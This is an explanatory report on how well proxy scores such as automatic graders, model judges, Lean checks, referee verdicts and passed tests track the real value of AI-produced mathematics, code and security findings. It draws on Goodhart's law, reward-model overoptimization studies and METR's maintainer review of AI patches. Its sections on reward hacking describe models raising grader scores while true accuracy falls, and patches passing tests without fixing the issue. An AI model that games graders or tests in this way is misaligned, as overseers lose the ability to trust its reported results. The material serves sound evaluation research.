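# Measuring whether AI research output is useful: proxy scores and real value in mathematics and security research

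## Why research output is judged by proxy measures

A proxy measure is something easy to observe, such as a passed test, that people use in place of what they want to know. Researchers have long judged one another's work this way because few of them can read everything in their own field. The accuracy of these measures matters more now that AI systems produce mathematical proofs, research code and reports of software flaws faster than specialists can examine them. It matters most in autonomous use, where people rely on AI output, or let an AI act on it, without an expert reviewing each result.

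In December 2025 Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, correctly solved problem 75 as it appeared on a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. When the team consulted outside experts, it discovered that the website listed the wrong question, copied accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated his own problem (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

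The problem asks for an infinite graph, a network of points and links, with certain colouring properties. A stronger version on the website omitted the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ points (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity), and another DeepMind model solved it with a larger graph. Checking the steps of a proof cannot reveal this kind of error, because the error is in the problem statement.

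As of December 2026, AI systems can solve major mathematical problems. OpenAI's system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. The computer-checked version proves a statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a June trial in which four systems between them earned passing grades on seven of ten unpublished research problems. Three of the four were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times, checks its work and combines the results. In security research, AI systems find previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

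### The components of research value

Research value is what a result is worth to its field. A valuable result is correct, answers the intended question, is new, matters, gives others something they can understand and build on, and credits the work it draws on. A result can meet any one of these criteria and still fail the next.

The solution to Problem 75 was correct but missed the intended question, whereas for Problem 124 nobody is sure what the intended question was. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a computer-checkable proof of Problem 124 in November 2025. Anh Nguyễn began an online discussion of it, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), in which Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős website, explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier version, from two obscure 1997 problem collections, but apparently not the harder one,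 from the original 1996 paper. Bloom added that Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997, but called this "pure speculation". According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the listed wording of Problem 728 was so vague that the first AI solution settled one reading without anyone knowing whether Erdős had meant it.

A solution can also answer the intended question without being new. Aletheia, and later GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, found a correct counterexample for Erdős problem 397. Feng and colleagues and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) both note that the problem is essentially one that China set in 2012 to choose its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happens often. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the entries up to 30 June 2026 in a volunteer-run register of AI work on the Erdős problems. It reports at least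 57 AI contributions without significant human help for which nobody had identified comparable literature, and at least 24 more for which somebody later did.

A new result may still be unimportant. A search found no earlier solution to problem 728, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods. Specialists on DeepMind's team thought that none of Aletheia's five apparently new solutions amounted to a research paper. Even when a problem has been open for a long time, it may be that nobody tried to solve it. Bloom said this was true of problem 124, which he had written on the website before moving on.

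Results that do matter can be hard to read. One problem in the second *First Proof* batch was a variant of a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be, which stood open for almost 50 years until Richard Schwartz answered it. Three AI systems solved the variant, but none supplied figures, which geometers need to follow such constructions. On another problem, in computability theory, the referees (specialists who judge work as they would for a journal) found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's exposition perhaps slightly better than that of a typical human solution. They also found its lack of citations egregious, since closely related arguments already existed in the literature. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the general risk that a model reproduces material from its training without naming the source. Anyone who wants to build on the result then has to find out where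 its ideas came from.

### Proxy measures in mathematics

The easiest measure to apply is whether the final answer matches a stored one. An automatic grader, a program that marks output without human judgement, can compare the two numbers or formulas. FrontierMath, a private set of several hundred expert-level problems, is graded this way. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that the same format suits training by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward. The grader doesn't check the argument, so a system can reach the right number by a wrong route. Many research questions also have no final number to compare, because they call for a proof.

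A model grader, an AI model that marks another model's output, costs a little more but can read the whole argument. Of the answers that Aletheia's model grader passed and that human graders could definitely mark right or wrong, 31.5% were technically correct. That figure is the grader's precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of good outputs before any check. When nearly all the proofs are bad, even a careful grader will pass more bad ones than good. A model grader will also miss errors that it shares with the model that wrote the proof, such as when both misread a term in the same way.

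A formal proof removes most of this doubt about correctness. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a harness for translating written proofs into Lean, argues that for proofs discovered by AI, the guarantee is the machine check rather than the prose. That is persuasive for correctness, but the kernel only checks the proof against a formal statement, and a person still has to make sure the statement says what its author meant. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of formal statements, have fixed 291 that didn't. When automated provers prove or disprove an entry, human inspection usually finds a fault in the entry.

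Lean's kernel can't check whether a result is new or important, or who deserves credit for it. One remedy is to have an expert choose the problems before the test instead of judging the results afterwards. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom started with 652 open problems, and Bloom picked 68 for their interest and difficulty. Only a Lean proof or disproof counts as a solution. Because Bloom selected the problems, a solution is some evidence of importance as well as correctness. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

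A referee's verdict is the next measure in order of cost. Referees can notice a misread question, a borrowed idea or an unreadable page, but the verdict reduces all of that to one grade. Under the rules of the second *First Proof* batch, a comprehensible and correct solution could be graded no lower than "minor revisions", however poor its exposition or citations. The rule was reasonable because the organisers wanted to measure correctness above all, but a reader who sees only the grade cannot tell a polished proof from one that a journal would send back for plagiarism.

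Later use by other researchers is the closest measure of research value, but it is also the slowest because it usually takes years. Occasionally it happens quickly, as when mathematicians working with Aletheia generalised its solution of Erdős problem 1051 into a research paper, which the *LeanMarathon* team then chose to formalise. Work can also go unused for reasons unrelated to its merit. A remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős problem 1089, but its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved it.

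### Proxy measures in security research

Security researchers look for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. Their measures also run from cheap to dear.

| Proxy measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved exercise | The system broke into a practice target | Whether it can find flaws in real software, where nobody has promised that there is one |
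| Reproduced crash | A second run with the same input made the program fail again | Whether an attacker could supply that input, or would gain anything from the failure |
| Confirmed flaw | The people who maintain the software agree that the defect is real | How much it matters, and whether somebody had already reported it |
| Severity rating | A score, often from 0 to 10, for the harm an attack could do | How likely an attack is, and how many people run the software in the vulnerable way |
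| Shipped fix | The maintainers changed the code and released the new version | Whether the change removes the whole cause, whether users install it, and whether the work deserved priority |

Suppose a program crashes when its owner loads a damaged settings file. Anyone can reproduce the crash, but an attacker who can already rewrite the owner's settings gains little by it. The finding is sound but there is no threat behind it, which makes it the security counterpart of problem 75. Someone has to read the report to see that. Maintainers call this work triage, which means sorting reports into real, unimportant and false. A false report takes up much of the time that a true one does, so the base rate matters here at least as much as in mathematics.

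### Why specialised fields rely on proxies

Few people can judge a specialised result. The organisers of the second *First Proof* batch wanted three referees for each of its ten problems, and needed several rounds of invitations to find all thirty. At least two referees then graded each of the 39 solutions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had attempted all ten problems for $117 in usage fees. The price of an attempt will probably keep falling, but the number of people who know von Neumann algebras and the literature on them will not grow to match.

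Judging is also slow, even after a solution is known to be correct. Feng and colleagues spent the most effort checking whether correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. Their count of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five because of earlier literature, not because of mathematical errors, so an announcement in the first week would have reported nearly twice as many.

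The importance of a result takes even longer to judge. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on a kind of dynamics that Richard Hamilton invented. The full value of that earlier work became clear only after Perelman had used it. Much of the important work in mathematics is finding the right question and the right definitions, and no proxy for this exists yet. The organisers of the second batch write that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure it. The available scores therefore cover the most measurable stage of research, which is proving statements that someone else has chosen.

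### Goodhart's law

When a score is rewarded, people work to raise it, and that work can change what the score means. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in central banking in *Problems of monetary management* (1975). Banks had targeted certain monetary measures because these had moved predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then broke down, most severely for the chosen targets. Goodhart's law, as worded in Steele's *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999), is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", to which Goodhart added "for control purposes". Steele stresses that the regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions of its time. Goodhart's later account, reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" and cites the 1984 reprint of *Problems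 of Monetary Management* as its source.

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had formulated a similar law. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in 1974, argues that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell's law also includes a claim that Goodhart's lacks, that the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. His clearest example is from Texarkana, where schools paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on that test. Campbell thought tests were valuable under normal teaching but misleading once the score became the aim.

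The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was writing about audits of British universities, which examined an institution's provision for education more than the education of its students. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* gives her wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a little too strong, since a measure that becomes a target can lose only some of its worth, and Goodhart himself wrote "tend".

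How much it loses depends partly on selection pressure, meaning how strongly people select or train for a high score. The banks and the Texarkana contractors knew what they were aiming at. With AI output, a gap between score and value can open without any such motive, because training and filtering favour whatever scores well, for good reasons or bad. The causes range from luck to deliberate gaming. Nobody was trying to exploit the misprint in problem 75, but a team that runs an AI system over hundreds of open problems and keeps the ones it solves is selecting for easy problems, and a misstated problem is often easier than the intended one.

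## Theory: how selecting on a score separates it from value

A score can mislead because it never tracked value, or because it tracked value well only until people began to select for it. People have to replace the first kind of score, but the second may still work if they select for it less strongly.

To find out why a score fails to track value, experts can judge a random sample of outputs, drawn before any selection, and compare their verdicts with the scores. If score and value are unrelated in that sample, the measure was bad from the start. If they are correlated in the sample but not among the top-scoring outputs, selection caused the failure.

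Both patterns occur when developers train language models on a reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a model trained for legal reasoning. The correlation between the reward and true accuracy stayed near zero throughout training, so the reward was a bad measure. Accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, while the answers grew 86 words longer and gained citations and legal jargon.

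*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward that was a good measure at first. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a cheap model grader that marked medical answers against a checklist. Every 20 steps, both this grader and a stronger one marked the model's answers to a separate test. Both marks rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's mark peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap grader's kept climbing to 72%. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either grader would only shift its curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose.

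*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods such as best-of-n, in which a system produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper proves that, for a broad class of such methods, true value either moves in one direction as selection increases or changes direction once. A bad measure can cause "immediate decline", in which any selection lowers true value. A spoiled measure causes true value to rise and then fall, which the paper calls reward hacking. True value can also rise throughout, or fall and then recover.

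### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Their scheme therefore excludes measures that were never related to the goal. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the **regressional** variant of Goodhart's law, anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose a team asks a model for 100 proofs of the same lemma and keeps the one that a model grader marks highest. The mark depends partly on the quality of the proof and partly on luck, such as phrasing the grader happens to favour. The chosen proof is probably good, but its mark probably overstates how good it is. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact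 measure.

In the **extremal** case, selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and value no longer holds. The measure may have been a simplification that worked only for ordinary cases, or the underlying process may change, as when a wind gauge under-reads above the speed it was built for. In mathematics, checking the final answer works well on routine exercises, where bad reasoning seldom produces the right number, but less well on problems that are too hard for the system. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual marking and found that false positives became more common as the benchmarks got harder. Drawing more samples did not close the gap between the two kinds of marking.

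The **causal** case arises when the person who uses the measure intervenes and so changes what produces it. Suppose well-staffed software projects both write sound code and close vulnerability reports quickly. A foundation that only observes closing times will learn something about the code. If it orders every project to close reports within a week, closing times will drop and the code will stay the same. This can happen even if nobody has misunderstood anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who knows exactly where the wind blows but changes it by building many windmills there.

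**Adversarial.** Other people with their own aims respond to the measure. Many companies pay a bounty for each confirmed flaw in their software. A dishonest contributor could slip a flaw into the code and report it later. The report would be accurate and the company would fix the flaw, but the software would be no safer than before the contributor added it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

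The variants call for different precautions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional error as the easiest to handle, since statistical methods can correct for it, and extremal error as harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt. An expert who has read only typical outputs has little evidence about atypical ones, and reading more typical outputs won't help much.

### The regressional case in numbers

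Let S be an output's score, V its value and E the grader's error, so that S = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. What value should we expect from an output with score p?

Take the quantity V − bS, where b is a constant, and choose b so that this quantity is uncorrelated with S. The covariance of V with S is var(V), because the error is independent of the value. The variance of S is var(V) + var(E). The covariance of V − bS with S is therefore var(V) − b(var(V) + var(E)), which is zero when

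b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

For normal variables, uncorrelated means independent. Knowing the score then says nothing about V − bS, whose average stays at zero, and so

expected value given score p = p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If value and error have equal variance, the ratio is one half, so on average half of a high score comes from value and the rest from error. The table below applies this to best-of-n selection, with both variances set to 1.

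| Number of outputs | Average score of the winner | Average value of the winner | Average value of the best output in the batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap between score and value grows from 1.09 to 2.29 as the batch grows from 10 to 1,000, so someone who reads only the scores will overestimate value by more as the batch grows. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The value of the top-scoring item also grows at every step, and nothing in this model makes it fall.

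Generating more outputs has diminishing returns, however, and a noisy grader makes those returns much smaller. If the error has nine times the variance of the value, the ratio of value variance to score variance falls from a half to a tenth. The best of 100 outputs is then worth 0.79, less than the best of 10 under the better grader. A team using the noisy grader would need tens of millions of outputs to reach 1.77, the value of the best of 100 under the better grader. Even when outputs are cheap and good judgement is expensive, at some point money does more good spent on the grader than on more outputs.

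*Embedded Agency* gives the correction for regressional error as "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying each score by the ratio. This corrects the forecast of the winning output's value but doesn't improve the output itself. It can change which output wins only if some scores are noisier than others. It also requires an estimate of the error variance, which a team can get only by having someone judge the true value of a sample of outputs.

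### When value stops rising

Value keeps rising in the normal model because very large errors are so rare that a very high score almost always reflects some value. Suppose instead that one output in 1,000 triggers a fault in the grading program and receives a huge, random score, whatever its value. In a batch of 10, the fault hardly ever appears, and the top-scoring output has an average value of 1.08. In a batch of 100, the average is 1.60. A batch of 1,000 contains at least one faulty score 63% of the time, and a faulty score always ranks first, so the average drops to 0.84. With 10,000 outputs, it is practically zero, about the same as for an output picked at random.

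The general result concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual reason is that one of them is enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens to outputs above a score threshold as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, the value has a sufficiently lighter tail and the two are independent, expected value returns to the average for unselected outputs. If the error is independent with a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, expected value rises without bound. (The proofs need slightly stronger conditions than plain "heavy" and "light".)

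Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed error. A model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift, because if an output's reward is inflated enough, the model needs to produce that output only rarely.

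*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further selection is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. In one of the harmful cases, value lies between 0 and 1 and the score's error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection becomes stricter, average value first rises and then drops sharply. This happens because a poor output needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same threshold, and power-law errors that exceed a high level tend to exceed it by a wide margin. The highest scores in the top group therefore tend to belong to its worse members.

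They calculate that with errors of this sort and a correlation of 0.9 between score and value across all outputs, keeping fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. The limits are far looser if the errors are normally distributed. A high correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to select on, unless one also knows something about its rare errors.

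The independence assumption is doubtful too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst outputs have the most erratic scores, so stricter selection lowers average value without limit. A milder version of this effect is plausible for model graders, whose scores may be most erratic on muddled proofs unlike any in their training data. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets up the theory without assuming independence.

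If value has a heavier tail than the error, however, selection works very well, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the benign case. A few research results matter far more than the rest, but research fits this case only if the score can reflect those differences. A pass mark is the same for a landmark theorem and a minor lemma, so the error is largest, and negative, for the results that matter most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the same difficulty for measures without a long tail of their own, and add that their theorems no longer apply to such measures.

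### Evidence from reward models

The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its score as the reward for training other models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against the smaller models, and measured how the large model's score changed.

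The true score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the true score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 outputs per question, then tested its predictions on runs with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the true score instead followed d(α − β log d).

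Gao and colleagues derive the same regression ratio as above and conclude that regressional error alone cannot explain a fall. They attribute most of it to extremal error. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Larger reward models were exploited less. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger models being trained did not exploit the reward more. But they thought the models of the time were too weak to manipulate their graders, and warned against extrapolating.

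Later work has found the rise and fall in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first improved and then dropped as the number of candidates grew. Accuracy kept improving under a more cautious selection rule that marked down untypical answers. Yang and colleagues tried hiding a random 30% to 50% of the checklist at each training step, so that no single item was a fixed target. On science questions, this raised the stronger grader's mark late in training by about 7 points, but the mark still fell by 16.4 points from its peak with half the checklist hidden, compared with 21.5 points with the full checklist.

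Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much selection a given amount of human feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes log M, selecting harder adds no gain and risks a loss. The gain grows slowly with feedback, since doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 20 comparisons to 160,000 in the idealised formula.

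They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 candidate answers per question, and the formula fitted the peak gains closely. They conclude that optimising against a reward model resembles picking from a series of normal draws with noisy information about which is better. This suggests that the simple model in the table also describes optimisation in practice, at least up to the peak. However, their experiment again used a large reward model as the truth. As Gao and colleagues say of their own setup, this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually wanted.

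### Base rates and second checks

Many checks on research give a pass or fail rather than a score. Suppose that 5% of a system's outputs are good, and that a check passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The check passes 47.5 good ones and 95 bad ones on average, so its precision is 47.5/142.5, or 33%. Most of what it accepts is bad, even though the check is right on about 90% of outputs. Aletheia's model grader has a similar precision, 31.5%.

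Rerunning the system until an attempt passes does not make the accepted attempt more likely to be good. Its chance is still 33%, however many failures came before it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this limits accuracy no matter how much computing is used. They studied programming exercises whose tests covered only some cases, and found that weaker models produced more false passes. When false passes were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. In a list of open problems, the hardest have the lowest base rate of good attempts, so a solution found after thousands of failures deserves more suspicion than one found immediately.

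A second check helps if its errors are independent of the original check's. If it also passes 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, about 45.1 good outputs and 9.5 bad ones remain, and precision rises to 83%, though the second check also rejects a few more good outputs. If it makes the same mistakes as the original, it passes the same 142.5 outputs and precision stays at 33%. If it copies the original's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, precision rises only to 47%.

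Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent AI graders are by having nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and comparing their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If k judges have an average error correlation r, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more such judges could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent votes would have given 99.99%.

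Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that better graders can share more of their errors. Three leading models from different companies each picked the better of two answers with 91% to 93% accuracy. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The errors of leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of small open models (0.07). Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information, from about 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% that the three models from different companies reached by themselves.

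Neither experiment used research proofs, and the annotators in Kohli's often disagreed, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a second check still adds most when it can fail only in different ways from the first, as with a literature search and a Lean kernel. Checks that share an input also share its errors, such as the misprint in Erdős problem 75.

### In defence of imperfect scores

A score can be badly wrong about every output and still be useful, because it can still put them in the right order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a score that equals true value plus a constant. The constant doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n under that score will never cause a systematic decline in value. The same holds for any score that always rises when value does, even if it rises by uneven amounts. Errors matter when they favour the outputs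 that selection picks.

Comparing systems is also easier than choosing a single output. If two systems each attempt 400 tasks and the scoring errors are independent, the errors largely average out, and the typical error in each system's mean score is a twentieth of the typical error on one task. A benchmark can therefore identify the better system even when its scores for individual answers are unreliable.

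This defence has limits, because a correct ranking does not show how much better one system is than another. If one system solves 60% of a test and another 40%, the first is probably better, but it need not be one and a half times as useful, and both may be far from doing publishable research. The next 20 points might bring a much larger gain in value, or almost none. Rankings can also be wrong when one system has trained harder on the score than the other. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the weaker grader ranked the model at step 600 above the model at step 240, while the stronger grader ranked them the other way round.

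Selecting on a good measure also usually helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the true score rose before it fell, and in the normal model it never falls. Even the 33% precision in the worked example is far better than the 5% base rate, and it spares an expert from reading 857 of 1,000 outputs. This is a strong case for using scores to decide what experts should read, but a weaker one for replacing the experts, because two of every three accepted outputs are still bad.

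### What theory cannot supply

The formulas require measurements of the base rate, the variance of the errors, the shape of their tail and how far different checks share them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They think the errors are probably not independent of value, and they don't expect every future reward to have light tails. Their result provides little evidence about a grader of research proofs or a program that confirms software crashes.

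Experts can estimate the ordinary errors by judging a random sample of outputs, as in controlled comparisons, but rare errors are much harder to catch this way. A sample of 100 outputs would miss the one-in-a-thousand grading fault nine times out of ten. A search over 1,000 outputs would encounter the fault more often than not, and would then select the faulty output as the best.

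## Controlled comparisons: automatic tests against expert judgement

Researchers can measure an automatic grader's ordinary errors by having both the grader and the people who would have to use the outputs mark the same set. Any difference between the marks then comes from the marking, not from the tasks or the model. The most careful comparisons of this kind involve software, including tools that scientists rely on.

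The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed code change, or patch, and either merge it into the project or send it back. A patch that fixes a reported issue usually comes with tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result. Researchers build benchmarks from issues that people have already fixed. They give an AI system the issue and the code from before the fix, keep the tests hidden, and run them on the patch the system writes. SWE-bench Verified, until recently the standard benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 such issues from 12 projects.

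Some of this carries over to specialised research. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, much as answer matching covers only the last line of an argument. In both cases, an expert who reads the work can notice faults that the check misses. But every issue in SWE-bench Verified had a known solution before any AI system tried it, unlike an open problem. Maintainers also reject working code for breaking a project's conventions, whereas conventions have no bearing on whether a theorem is true. A Lean kernel checks every step of a proof, while tests leave most possible inputs untried. The software studies are therefore good evidence that passing a check differs from satisfying an expert, and of some reasons why, but they provide little evidence of how large the gap is in, say, number theory.

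### A pilot on 18 tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began with a small trial, reported in its *Research Update* of August 2025. Staff tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large, mature projects. The model's patches passed the hidden tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). Staff then read 15 of the patches, including the four that had passed, and found none that a project could merge without changes. They guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had taken on average for the original tasks.

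One of the four passing patches lacked the core function it was supposed to add, and none of the four included adequate tests of its own. Faults in documentation and formatting were about as common among passing patches as among failing ones, so the hidden tests gave little information about them. The trial had only four passing patches and used METR's own staff as judges, so its findings needed to be checked in a better trial.

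### The March 2026 study

In March 2026 METR published a comparison in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

METR kept the reviews as close to normal as it could. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR did not tell them which. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, two decisions that favoured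 the AI patches.

METR counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected, without a review. This would exaggerate the gap if good patches often failed the tests. METR looked at 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which a valid patch had failed. It hadn't chosen these patches at random, but correcting for an error rate of that size gave similar results.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

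Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection does not prove that a patch is bad. To measure this inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

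On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to something they would merge, which suggests that many of the rejections were over taste or small points.

Dividing by 0.68 may overstate the models' performance, because it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept a tenth of the bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%, since 0.68 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.59 is about 0.34. On the other hand, maintainers might have accepted some old human patches because they recognised them. The real baseline would then be below 68%, and the corrected AI scores should be higher.

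### The size of the gap and the reasons for it

After correcting for inconsistent reviewers, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the correction, roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, so the precision of the tests was about one half.

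The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's. But if the tests were a good guide to mergeability, it would be a strange coincidence for all three projects to show a gap.

METR tested whether maintainers were rejecting patches only because they lacked finishing touches. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' corrected scores were still roughly half their test scores.

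The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke something else, and some did not fix the issue at all, despite passing the tests. The last kind is the most worrying for research, because a verbose patch can still be correct, but here the tests failed to detect that the patch didn't work.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus did hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by the maintainers' standard, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Neither score shows this progress well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5 passed about as many tests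 as Claude 4.5 Sonnet but wrote noticeably worse code.

### The same gap in minutes

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, its best-known measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model spends. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

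| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to the maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates the overstatement for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at roughly sevenfold. This figure largely describes the same thing as the 24-percentage-point gap, though it sounds much worse. Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

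Suppose a model's odds of success on a task of length t are √(T/t), where T is its time horizon. If T is 50 minutes, the model succeeds on a 50-minute task half the time. If T is 8 minutes, its odds on the same task are √(8/50), or 0.4 to 1, so it succeeds 29% of the time. A sixfold difference in time horizon therefore produces a difference of 21 percentage points in the success rate on that task.

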